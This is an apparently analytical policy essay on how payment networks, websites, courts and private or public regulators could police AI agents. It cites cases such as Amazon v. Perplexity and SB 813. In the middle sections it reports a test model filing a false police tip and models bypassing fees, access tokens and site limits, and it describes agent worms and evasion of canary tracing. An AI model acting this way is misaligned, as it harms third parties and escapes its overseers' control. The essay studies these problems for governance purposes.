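App stores are willing to exclude popular products. Apple removed the game Fortnite in August 2020, within hours of its developer adding a way to pay that bypassed Apple's commission. But Apple was protecting its own revenue, so the case is weak evidence of how a store would respond if an agent harmed a third party. A phone's operating system can also stop an app from controlling other apps. Neither method works on an agent that runs on a remote server.

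### Who may enter a website

Website owners suffer many of the harms that payment networks miss, and they can refuse visitors. Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) reported in November that some retail sites accept shopping agents while others, including Amazon, block them. To admit some agents and block others, a site needs to know whose agent is visiting.

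Web Bot Auth, a standard that an internet standards body is developing, lets a website identify the agents that visit it. As in Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent signs its requests, and the site checks each signature against a registry of known agents. Mastercard's *The Rails for Agentic Commerce* lists Cloudflare, GoDaddy, Google and AWS among the standard's supporters, and says that Mastercard, Visa and American Express build their own agent checks on it. The standard doesn't depend on a purchase, so a library or a police force could use it as easily as a shop. If an agent overloaded the site, the owner could report it by name and provide a record of its requests.

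The signature shows who runs the agent, but not whether it behaves well, and a provider can leave it out. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving agents a reason to identify themselves. A site could offer them a separate channel with simpler pages and higher request limits, and could close that channel in an emergency without shutting out people. The paper warns that this incentive may soon weaken, because agents are getting better at using pages designed for people.

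In the leading court case, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its user. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts at their direction, in breach of Amazon's terms and without disclosing that it was an AI agent. Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. In March 2026 a district court granted an injunction against Perplexity, reasoning that the assistant needed Amazon's permission as well as the customers'.

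The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the injunction on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the CFAA to AI agents, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The statute penalises whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, through the user's own computer. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person" (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal charges. Amazon challenged the ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

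The court considered only whether Amazon was likely to win under those two statutes, and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds. Its reasoning may not protect an agent that visits sites from its provider's servers instead of the user's computer. Eric Goldman, the law professor who published McCarthy's article, compares this case with an older one that Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company whose software helped brokers buy scarce tickets. As Goldman understands the facts, RMG also relayed brokers' requests through many internet addresses to avoid blocks. A provider that helped its users evade blocks in this way might still be liable.

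The court also noted that Amazon could regulate access through its terms for users. Other retailers are doing so. KQED's *Too Many Bots in the Kitchen?* (2026) reports that in October Williams-Sonoma barred customers from letting AI agents shop on its sites without its written permission, and made customers responsible for all activity on their accounts. These terms bind the customer, but it is the provider that built the agent and can repair it, and the provider has no contract with the retailer. A registry for Web Bot Auth could supply one by listing a provider's key only if the provider accepted rules of conduct and agreed to pay for breaches.

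### Three cases

Payment networks are well placed to deal with a shopping agent that spends $160 when its limit is $100. The agent's provider needs access to payments, and the card networks already register agents or their providers. The network can compare the charge with the signed limit, and the user has a reason to complain. Only the fifth condition is in doubt, because the networks have not yet made a bank responsible for the provider's mistakes. A model provider might find the same error in its transcripts, but it would need the payment record to know what the user lost.

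In the second case, which involved no payment, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform sample tasks on randomly selected web pages on 18 July 2026. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip went into the site's records as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October.

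A card network would have had no payment to detect or reverse, and an app store had no part in the test. The police had a record of the tip but no reason to suspect that an AI model had sent it. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to the model. It reported the tip, began changing its training and, according to Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of misconduct that a payment network would also have struggled to detect, including getting around a fee or an access token to reach data. Because Anthropic was the model provider, the agent's operator and its user in this case, it decided its own penalty, and a less open company could have kept the incident secret.

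If Anthropic had signed its test traffic using Web Bot Auth and the police site had checked for signatures, the site could have rejected the form automatically or reported it to Anthropic the same day. A rulebook would need to cover tests as well as products for this to work.

Agents that don't sign may also be traceable. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes putting distinctive text, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The company that serves the agent can then search its records for the canary and find the account. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. Others carry their signal in the meaning of the text, so rewording doesn't remove it, and an agent that filters them out does its task less well. A website owner could then complain about an agent without every agent having to register in advance, but only if the company serving it keeps records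 and is willing to search them.

In the third case, someone runs an open-weight model on rented servers and has it buy data through x402, an open protocol for paying within an ordinary web request. The agent asks a server for data, and the server replies with a price. The agent signs a payment in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar, and repeats its request. The server checks the payment itself or through a service called a facilitator. The payment settles on a blockchain, and the server sends the data.

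Suppose this agent buys contact details and sends fraudulent messages to the people on the list. No card network handles the payment, and x402 has no equivalent of a chargeback. The model's developer has no account to close. The host can close one, but the owner can move to another host or to a computer at home. A facilitator can refuse to process the payments, although a seller can accept payment without one. The issuers of the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens at an address, but an owner who learns of the risk early can move the money to a new address in seconds. Websites can block unsigned agents, but that would not protect people who receive the messages by email. Several gatekeepers could slow this agent down, but no one able to compensate the victims is responsible for what it does.

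### Exit and rivalry between gatekeepers

The threat of exclusion is only as strong as the gap between a network and the next best alternative. In an earlier example, a provider could save $2 million by skipping a test, and its chance of being caught was 10%. With access worth $40 million and a fine of $100,000, a 50% chance of exclusion was about enough to deter it. Suppose the provider could earn $30 million of that $40 million through stablecoins instead. Exclusion would then cost it only $10 million. Even if the network always excluded a provider it caught, the expected penalty would be

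0.1 × ($100,000 + $10,000,000) = $1.01 million

The provider would still gain by skipping the test, no matter how much the chance of exclusion rose. To change that, the network would need a much larger fine or better detection.

For now, x402 is a small alternative to the card networks. *The Industry Builds Its Own Regulator* (Vaughn, 2026) puts x402's total at 200 million transactions, about as many as Visa processes in six hours, though the article seems to be written by an AI and the figure may be unreliable. Small payments for data are also a poor substitute for card payments at most shops. But leaving the card networks could quickly become easier, because an agent, unlike a person, can switch payment methods without learning a new habit.

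Rivalry between gatekeepers doesn't always lower standards. Suppose obeying a strict network costs a provider an extra $0.02 per task, and each completed task is worth $0.50 to it. A lax network saves the $0.02, but some websites refuse the agents it approves. The provider does better with the strict network if

share of tasks refused × $0.50 > $0.02

so the lax network loses its advantage once sites refuse more than 4% of tasks. If sites can't tell which network approved an agent, they can't refuse selectively, and the lax network wins.

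Privacy seals show what can happen when websites choose their certifier and visitors bear the harm. Chan and colleagues recount that the company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

Who chooses also matters in payments. A shop may prefer stablecoins because the customer can't reverse the payment through a chargeback. Competition between payment methods will tend to weaken that protection if shops choose the method, but could strengthen it if users choose and understand the difference. American Express seems to expect the latter, since it has promised to cover agents' errors. Gatekeepers could also agree on a common minimum standard, but jointly refusing to serve a provider would carry the same antitrust risks as any joint exclusion.

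### When misconduct spreads between agents

Expelling a dishonest dealer removes the problem and warns other dealers. Suspending one AI agent may achieve much less, because misconduct can involve many agents at once. Chan and colleagues note that an agent could split a harmful task among helper agents it creates. They also discuss worms, which are text or images that manipulate an agent into passing them on to other agents.

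A gatekeeper that suspended only the first agent would leave the rest running and have to find each one separately. If a worm spread among the agents using a booking site, for example, the site might have to close its whole agent channel until the agents' providers dealt with it.

Sanctioning a single agent is unlikely to be enough when agents work in teams. A provider should have to pause every agent involved, clear any harmful instructions from their memory, and retest the agents before they resume. The agent IDs that Chan and colleagues describe would help because they can link an agent to the helper agents it creates. If a team includes agents from several providers, each provider would need to learn of any incident quickly.

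Limiting what agents can do may work better than punishing them. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes a 1993 experiment with computer traders that bid at random. When the market's rules prevented them from trading at a loss, they allocated goods almost as efficiently as people did, but without that rule they did not. A payment token capped at $100 works the same way, because even an agent that has learned to overspend can't exceed the cap. This approach requires a rule that software can check, which is easy to write for a spending limit but hard to write for false statements to the police.

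### How far payment control could reach

Payment networks may have more influence over commercial conduct than agents' own purchases suggest. A provider whose agents only write code doesn't need them to make payments, but it usually sells subscriptions by card. With a million subscribers at $20 a month, it would collect $240 million a year. Selling by card makes the provider a merchant under contract with an acquirer, a contract it doesn't have when its agent shops for a user.

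A card network could use that contract to set rules for conduct that involves no payment. It might require providers to sign their agents' web traffic, obey a site's refusal and answer reports of harm within a few days. Mastercard did something similar in 2021 when it made adult sites review content before publishing it. A payment network could also have disrupted most of the spam trade through the few banks that handled its payments, even though the network can't see spam emails. People break rules in business mainly to make money, and most of them need a bank or card network to collect it. On this view, a separate enforcement system for commercial agents would mostly duplicate one that already has contracts, identity checks and solvent banks.

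I find no better argument for relying on payment networks, and it is persuasive for consumer fraud, overspending and the sale of illegal services.

Enforcement through a card network is weaker where revenue does not depend on that network. Large companies often pay for software by invoice and bank transfer, and some agents are free. Owners of open-weight models may have no subscribers to lose.

Payment networks would also depend on others to find the misconduct. When an agent overloads a website, the site has no charge to dispute and card issuers lose nothing, so a network has little reason of its own to investigate. Its staff would have to judge questions outside payments, such as whether an agent had ignored a site's refusal or misread it. The removal of lawful games from Steam and itch.io suggests that banks and processors would drop lawful services too if the rules were vague.

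The Philadelphia tip falls almost entirely outside this system. Anthropic sells subscriptions, so a card network could in theory have fined Anthropic's acquirer over the tip. But the test involved no customer or sale, and the threat of losing card payments would have been far out of proportion to one form that went into a spam folder. A registry of signing keys could respond more sensibly by requiring Anthropic to notify the police promptly and suspending the test agent's key until the company fixed the fault. If a provider repeatedly ignored such a registry, a card network could use the registry's published findings as evidence when deciding for itself whether to keep serving the provider.

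## What public law adds to private rules

Payment networks rely on public law at almost every step. Courts enforce their contracts, government examiners inspect their member banks, and statutes set the minimum a bank must do for a defrauded customer. Companies that might act as gatekeepers for AI agents can also enforce contracts in court, but they have little comparable support from examiners or statutes. Several proposals would give private AI regulators their own legal basis, and a few US states have begun to enact parts of these proposals.

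### How the state supports payment rules

An acquirer's promise to answer for a merchant is worth more because government examiners check that the acquirer can pay. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, points out that AI developers face no similar examination. US examiners visit banks regularly and look for risks before customers lose money, while agencies such as the FTC usually act against a developer only after harm occurs. Banks must also vet their suppliers and remain responsible for work they outsource. If a bank sponsored an agent provider, examiners could ask how the bank checks that provider, although the paper warns that even a diligent bank may be unable to see how an agent works internally.

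Statutory rights give customers a minimum level of protection that payment networks cannot remove. Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when electronic payments were about as new as purchases by agents are now. The act makes the bank prove that the customer authorised a disputed payment. The Consumer Bankers Association credits it with making people confident enough to give up cash and cheques. The networks can withdraw their own zero-liability policies, but these go further than the act, which sets no limit on a debit card user's later losses if the user fails to report fraud within 60 days.

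The state also regulates some prices. In 2010, Congress told the Federal Reserve to limit the fees large issuers charge on debit card purchases, and the resulting rule allowed 21 cents plus 0.05% of the purchase. An issuer that had effective measures against fraud and kept them up to date could charge one cent more, or 27 cents in total on a $100 purchase. Rewarding precautions in this way, without prescribing a technology, would also suit AI agents.

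The US Treasury has gone furthest in adopting private rules. Its regulation on government ACH payments (31 CFR Part 210) makes a stated edition of Nacha's rulebook binding on those payments, with exceptions. The Treasury leaves out Nacha's enforcement system and uses its own procedure to recover benefits paid after a recipient's death. Nacha's amendments apply to government payments only after the Treasury accepts them in a public notice. A government that buys AI agents could adopt a private rulebook in the same way. The rulebook would gain a large user, and officials could still reject any rule they thought too weak.

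### Which protections came first

| Protection | What came first |
|---|---|
| Credit card billing disputes | Law: Congress passed the Fair Credit Billing Act in 1974, and the networks adapted their rules |
| 60-day return of unauthorised consumer ACH debits | Law: Nacha's deadline closely tracks the federal period for reporting errors |
| Limits on large issuers' debit card fees | Law |
| Zero liability for card fraud | Network rules, which still exceed the law |
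| US liability shift for chip cards | Network rules, with no government mandate |
| Card data security (PCI DSS) | Network rules, which Nevada later wrote into state law |
| Refunds for British scam victims | A voluntary code, under official pressure, and then a legal duty |

Networks seem to have added protections before the law required them when doing so attracted customers or reduced their members' fraud losses, but only after the law required them when the protections mainly cost members money. Card networks may therefore offer to cover some mistakes by AI agents without being required to, as American Express has, because shoppers would otherwise hesitate to use agents.

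Payment networks have less reason to stop an agent provider from taking secret payments to favour particular shops. A user who receives decent shoes at a slightly high price is unlikely to dispute the charge, so the practice would not show up in a dispute ratio. One participant at the Consumer Bankers Association's 2025 symposium suggested copying a US mortgage law that bans payments for referrals. The paper adds that human agents owe their clients a duty of loyalty, but it is unclear whether software agents do.

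### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that companies buy regulation from licensed private firms. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, which such a scheme would regulate. They argue that governments are too slow to turn legal aims into technical tests, while industry standards bodies have no democratic authority to settle questions such as what counts as unfair treatment. Their scheme divides the work as follows:

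1. The government sets the result it wants, either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle.
2. It licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve that result.
3. It requires every company in the field to hire one of them. A company can compare their prices and methods, and can switch.
4. The private regulator sets technical requirements, monitors the company and can fine it.
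5. The government audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients fall short.

For shopping agents, a government might require that no more than one purchase in 1,000 exceed the user's stated limits. One private regulator might test agents before release, while another might compare live purchases with signed mandates. Each could keep its licence as long as its clients met the target.

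A company may prefer a lenient private regulator, just as it may prefer a lenient PCI DSS assessor. The threat of losing its licence is meant to keep a regulator strict, but this works only if the government checks the regulator's work. Hadfield and Clark cite two failures of oversight. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their errors. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, the US aviation regulator had too little money to oversee the safety work it left to Boeing. Hadfield and Clark expect that supervising five or ten private regulators would be easier than supervising 1,000 companies, but the government would still need its own experts and a secure budget.

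Competition between private regulators may also fail. If only two or three companies build a certain kind of AI, they cannot support several regulators. There are enough agent providers to do so, but there may be too few companies training the most capable models.

A larger difficulty is that the government can judge results only for harms that happen often. Several thousand purchases would show whether a regulator's clients were far above a limit of one error in 1,000. For a one-in-a-million harm, even millions of purchases might be too few. For the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon, Hadfield and Clark would have an expert group judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. That is sensible, but the government would then be licensing regulators because it finds their methods persuasive, without having measured their results.

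### Ball's exchange of oversight for legal protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) draws on regulatory markets but lets developers choose whether to join. A government commission would license private bodies, which would publish safety standards and audit each participating developer once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil claims for injury and damage) over harm that a user caused by misusing its model. The developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdrew the developer's certificate.

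Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators are not liable when a caller commits fraud. He argues that without some protection from liability, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, one case at a time. He also notes that only about half of the money paid in US tort cases reaches the victims.

The exchange works better for some kinds of agent misconduct than for others. If a user has an agent send fraudulent messages, the certified developer is protected. But if an agent spends $160 when its limit is $100, the user has not misused anything, so the protection probably would not apply and the provider would gain little from certification. The scheme is also designed for developers of the most advanced models, although Ball suggests that startups selling agents built on other companies' models might have their own private body.

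Under this bargain, the people who receive the fraudulent messages would lose a claim against a company that might have prevented the fraud, and they would have had no say in the standard that replaced it. Ball offers two milder versions. The protection could stop at a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage, or the law could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care and let the victim prove otherwise. The presumption seems fairer to outsiders, though Ball expects that fewer developers would join.

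Revoking a private body's licence would end the protection of every developer it had certified, to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body. Suppose the protection is worth $20 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body costs $2 million a year less to satisfy than a strict one. If revocation cost the developer a full year of protection, the expected loss would exceed the savings once the yearly chance of revocation passed 10%. But if the developer could be certified elsewhere within three months, it would lose only $5 million, and the threshold would rise to 40%. Easy switching, which regulatory markets need for competition, therefore weakens this penalty. A commission might also hesitate to remove protection from several leading developers because of one developer's failure.

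### Independent verification organisations

Legislators have mostly taken up a narrower idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which is a licensed private body that checks an AI system against safety criteria and reports what it finds. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) argues that lawmakers are moving ahead before anyone has worked out how IVOs should operate. Its four authors work for organisations that include AI evaluation bodies, so they know the field but may also have an interest in its growth.

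They want to end the arrangement in which AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but the companies still control the terms. The paper proposes these safeguards against capture:

- Companies pay into a compulsory fund, and a separately governed administrator chooses and pays the IVO. A company may object that an IVO has a conflict of interest or lacks a qualification, but may not pick another.
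- The IVO earns its fee by completing agreed stages of work, whatever it concludes.
- An IVO may not sell advice or repairs to a company it evaluates, and evaluators with shares in that company must stand aside.
- An oversight body reviews a mixture of random cases, high-stakes cases and cases that drew credible complaints. It can stop giving an IVO new work or withdraw its status.
- If a company withholds evidence, the IVO may report that it could not reach a conclusion, so secrecy does not earn a pass.

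The fund resembles that of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US public companies. The law requires those companies to pay for the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, oversees its budget.

Kalkar and colleagues also say that those who write standards should not apply them. Under that rule, AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, would have to give up some of its roles. Assigning evaluators stops companies from shopping for a lenient one, but it removes much of the competition that Hadfield and Clark rely on to improve methods. This tradeoff seems worthwhile as long as few buyers can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

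An IVO's finding would cover one version of a system in one setting. This narrow scope suits agents well, since the same model may be safe for drafting emails but unsafe with a bank card. IVOs would have to repeat their evaluations often, however, because leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. Regulators, courts and insurers could act on a finding as evidence, but the finding itself would not allow or ban the system. Many of the necessary institutions, including the fund administrator and the bodies that would certify evaluators, do not exist yet.

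### What legislatures have done so far

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, says the law takes effect on 1 January and sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813* (2026) shows that the title of the version the state senate passed in January referred to a new AI Standards and Safety Commission. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 2029 and will then bar unregistered people from auditing compliance with state law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both bills, while a software trade association opposed them because they could add to a patchwork of conflicting rules.

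The table follows Kalkar and colleagues' survey of US measures as of October 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must companies use a verifier? | Who approves verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | No | Government Operations Agency |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law, as a pilot with up to five IVOs | No, but verification can support a company's defence in civil cases | Department of Consumer Protection |
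| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | No agency named |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | No | Attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft | Audits twice a year for frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress | Yes, very large frontier developers, twice a year | Department of Commerce |

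California will therefore approve verifiers, but hiring one will be voluntary. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, though no agency will have approved them. Connecticut's pilot is the closest to Ball's exchange, but it offers help in court instead of immunity. Virginia has only commissioned a study.

Most of these measures focus on catastrophic risks from the largest models, so few would do much about agents' everyday conduct. Kalkar and colleagues report that a draft bill from Anthropic would allow government action only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that overloads a website or sends the police a false tip would fall far below that threshold.

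The federal proposals, none of which is law, have also changed since that survey. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that a revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, leaving less for private verifiers to do.

### FINRA, a private regulator under a public agency

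The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private regulator with full legal backing. It writes and enforces rules for US securities brokers, and their fees pay for most of its work. Federal law requires nearly every firm that deals in securities with the public to join. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. A broker that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court, whereas a bank that Mastercard fines can ask only Mastercard for a review.

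| Scheme | Who licenses the private body | Who pays it | What compliance earns | If the private body fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government | The company, which chooses it | Permission to operate | It can lose its licence, and its clients must switch |
| Ball | A government commission | Not specified | Protection from tort suits over users' misuse | It can lose its licence, and its clients lose their protection |
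| Kalkar and colleagues | A public or independent oversight body | A compulsory fund | Evidence for regulators, courts and insurers | It can lose new work or its status |
| FINRA | The SEC, under a federal statute | Its members | The right to deal with the public | The SEC can overturn its decisions, change its rules or restrict its powers |

Compulsory membership keeps firms from avoiding rules by quitting the organization that sets them, which payment networks cannot do. An agent provider that dislikes card rules may be able to switch to stablecoins, but a broker that leaves FINRA generally has to leave the business. Public oversight does not guarantee competence, however. FINRA and the SEC both failed for years to detect Bernard Madoff's investment fraud, although his firm was a FINRA member.

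Legal backing also brings constitutional limits. FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities through a fast procedure, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington blocked it from doing so before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought a private body probably could not use government power to put a firm out of business without that review. A law that made AI companies obey a private regulator would probably need the same safeguard. Suspending an AI agent in an emergency, with a public agency reviewing the decision within days, might be easier to defend than immediate expulsion, but the court did not decide that question.

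Public supervision can also reduce the antitrust risk of joint rules, though a licence alone may not be enough. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that a North Carolina dental board run mostly by practising dentists had no immunity from antitrust law, because the state did not actively supervise it. A state that licensed a body controlled by rival AI companies would likewise have to review the body's decisions for it to have immunity.

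### The case for leaving agents to network rules

Several participants at the Consumer Bankers Association's symposium thought it too early for new laws, worrying that early answers from regulators would become permanent and stifle innovation. Only a small minority wanted legislation. The association's paper suggests that industry write network rules for developers, merchants and banks, since private standards can change faster than statutes. Card networks could then refuse uncertified agents, much as they require compliance with PCI DSS. Licensing by each state would be slower. A money transmitter can spend two years and $1 million getting licences in 49 states, which few startups could afford.

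Visa's rules for agents came out three months after the paper and support its argument about speed. The argument is weaker on consumer protection. Card networks built their zero-liability policies on top of statutory rights, and those rights may not protect a user whose agent exceeds its instructions. Major US banks have responded to agents by shifting liability to customers. Private rules may suffice for registration, signatures and dispute procedures, but there is little sign that they will set minimum consumer protections where the law lacks them.

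Licensing might also be worth its cost for some providers. A participant who favoured licensing pointed out that states could require a surety bond, a guarantee from a third party that would pay customers if the provider could not. A new provider that no bank was willing to sponsor would then still have a solvent guarantor. The size of the bond could rise with the amount of money the provider's agents control, so that a small startup would not need the same bond as a large company.

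### The case for direct public regulation

A statute can bind companies that would never join a private scheme and protect people who have no contract with those companies. Britain, for example, made banks refund scam victims. Elected officials can also answer for choices such as how much risk to strangers is acceptable in return for cheaper services.

The European Union's AI Act is the main test of this approach. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act suits agents poorly because it assumes that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company's role is clear. Most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, a category that excludes many agents. The EU has postponed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

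The act also relies on private rule-making, leaving much of the detail to industry standards and a voluntary code of practice. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies' influence over both could weaken the limits on agents. They also doubt that governments have the expertise and money to supervise agents closely. These findings count against regulating agents as if they were fixed products, but they do not show that the state should leave regulation to industry. A legislature could impose a few lasting duties, such as identifying an agent's provider and compensating outsiders, and leave the technical tests to bodies that can revise them every few months.

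Some offenders, such as a fraudster running an open-weight model on rented servers, will stay outside any private scheme. Criminal law already applies to them, and investigators can compel hosts and stablecoin issuers to hand over records that a card network could only request.
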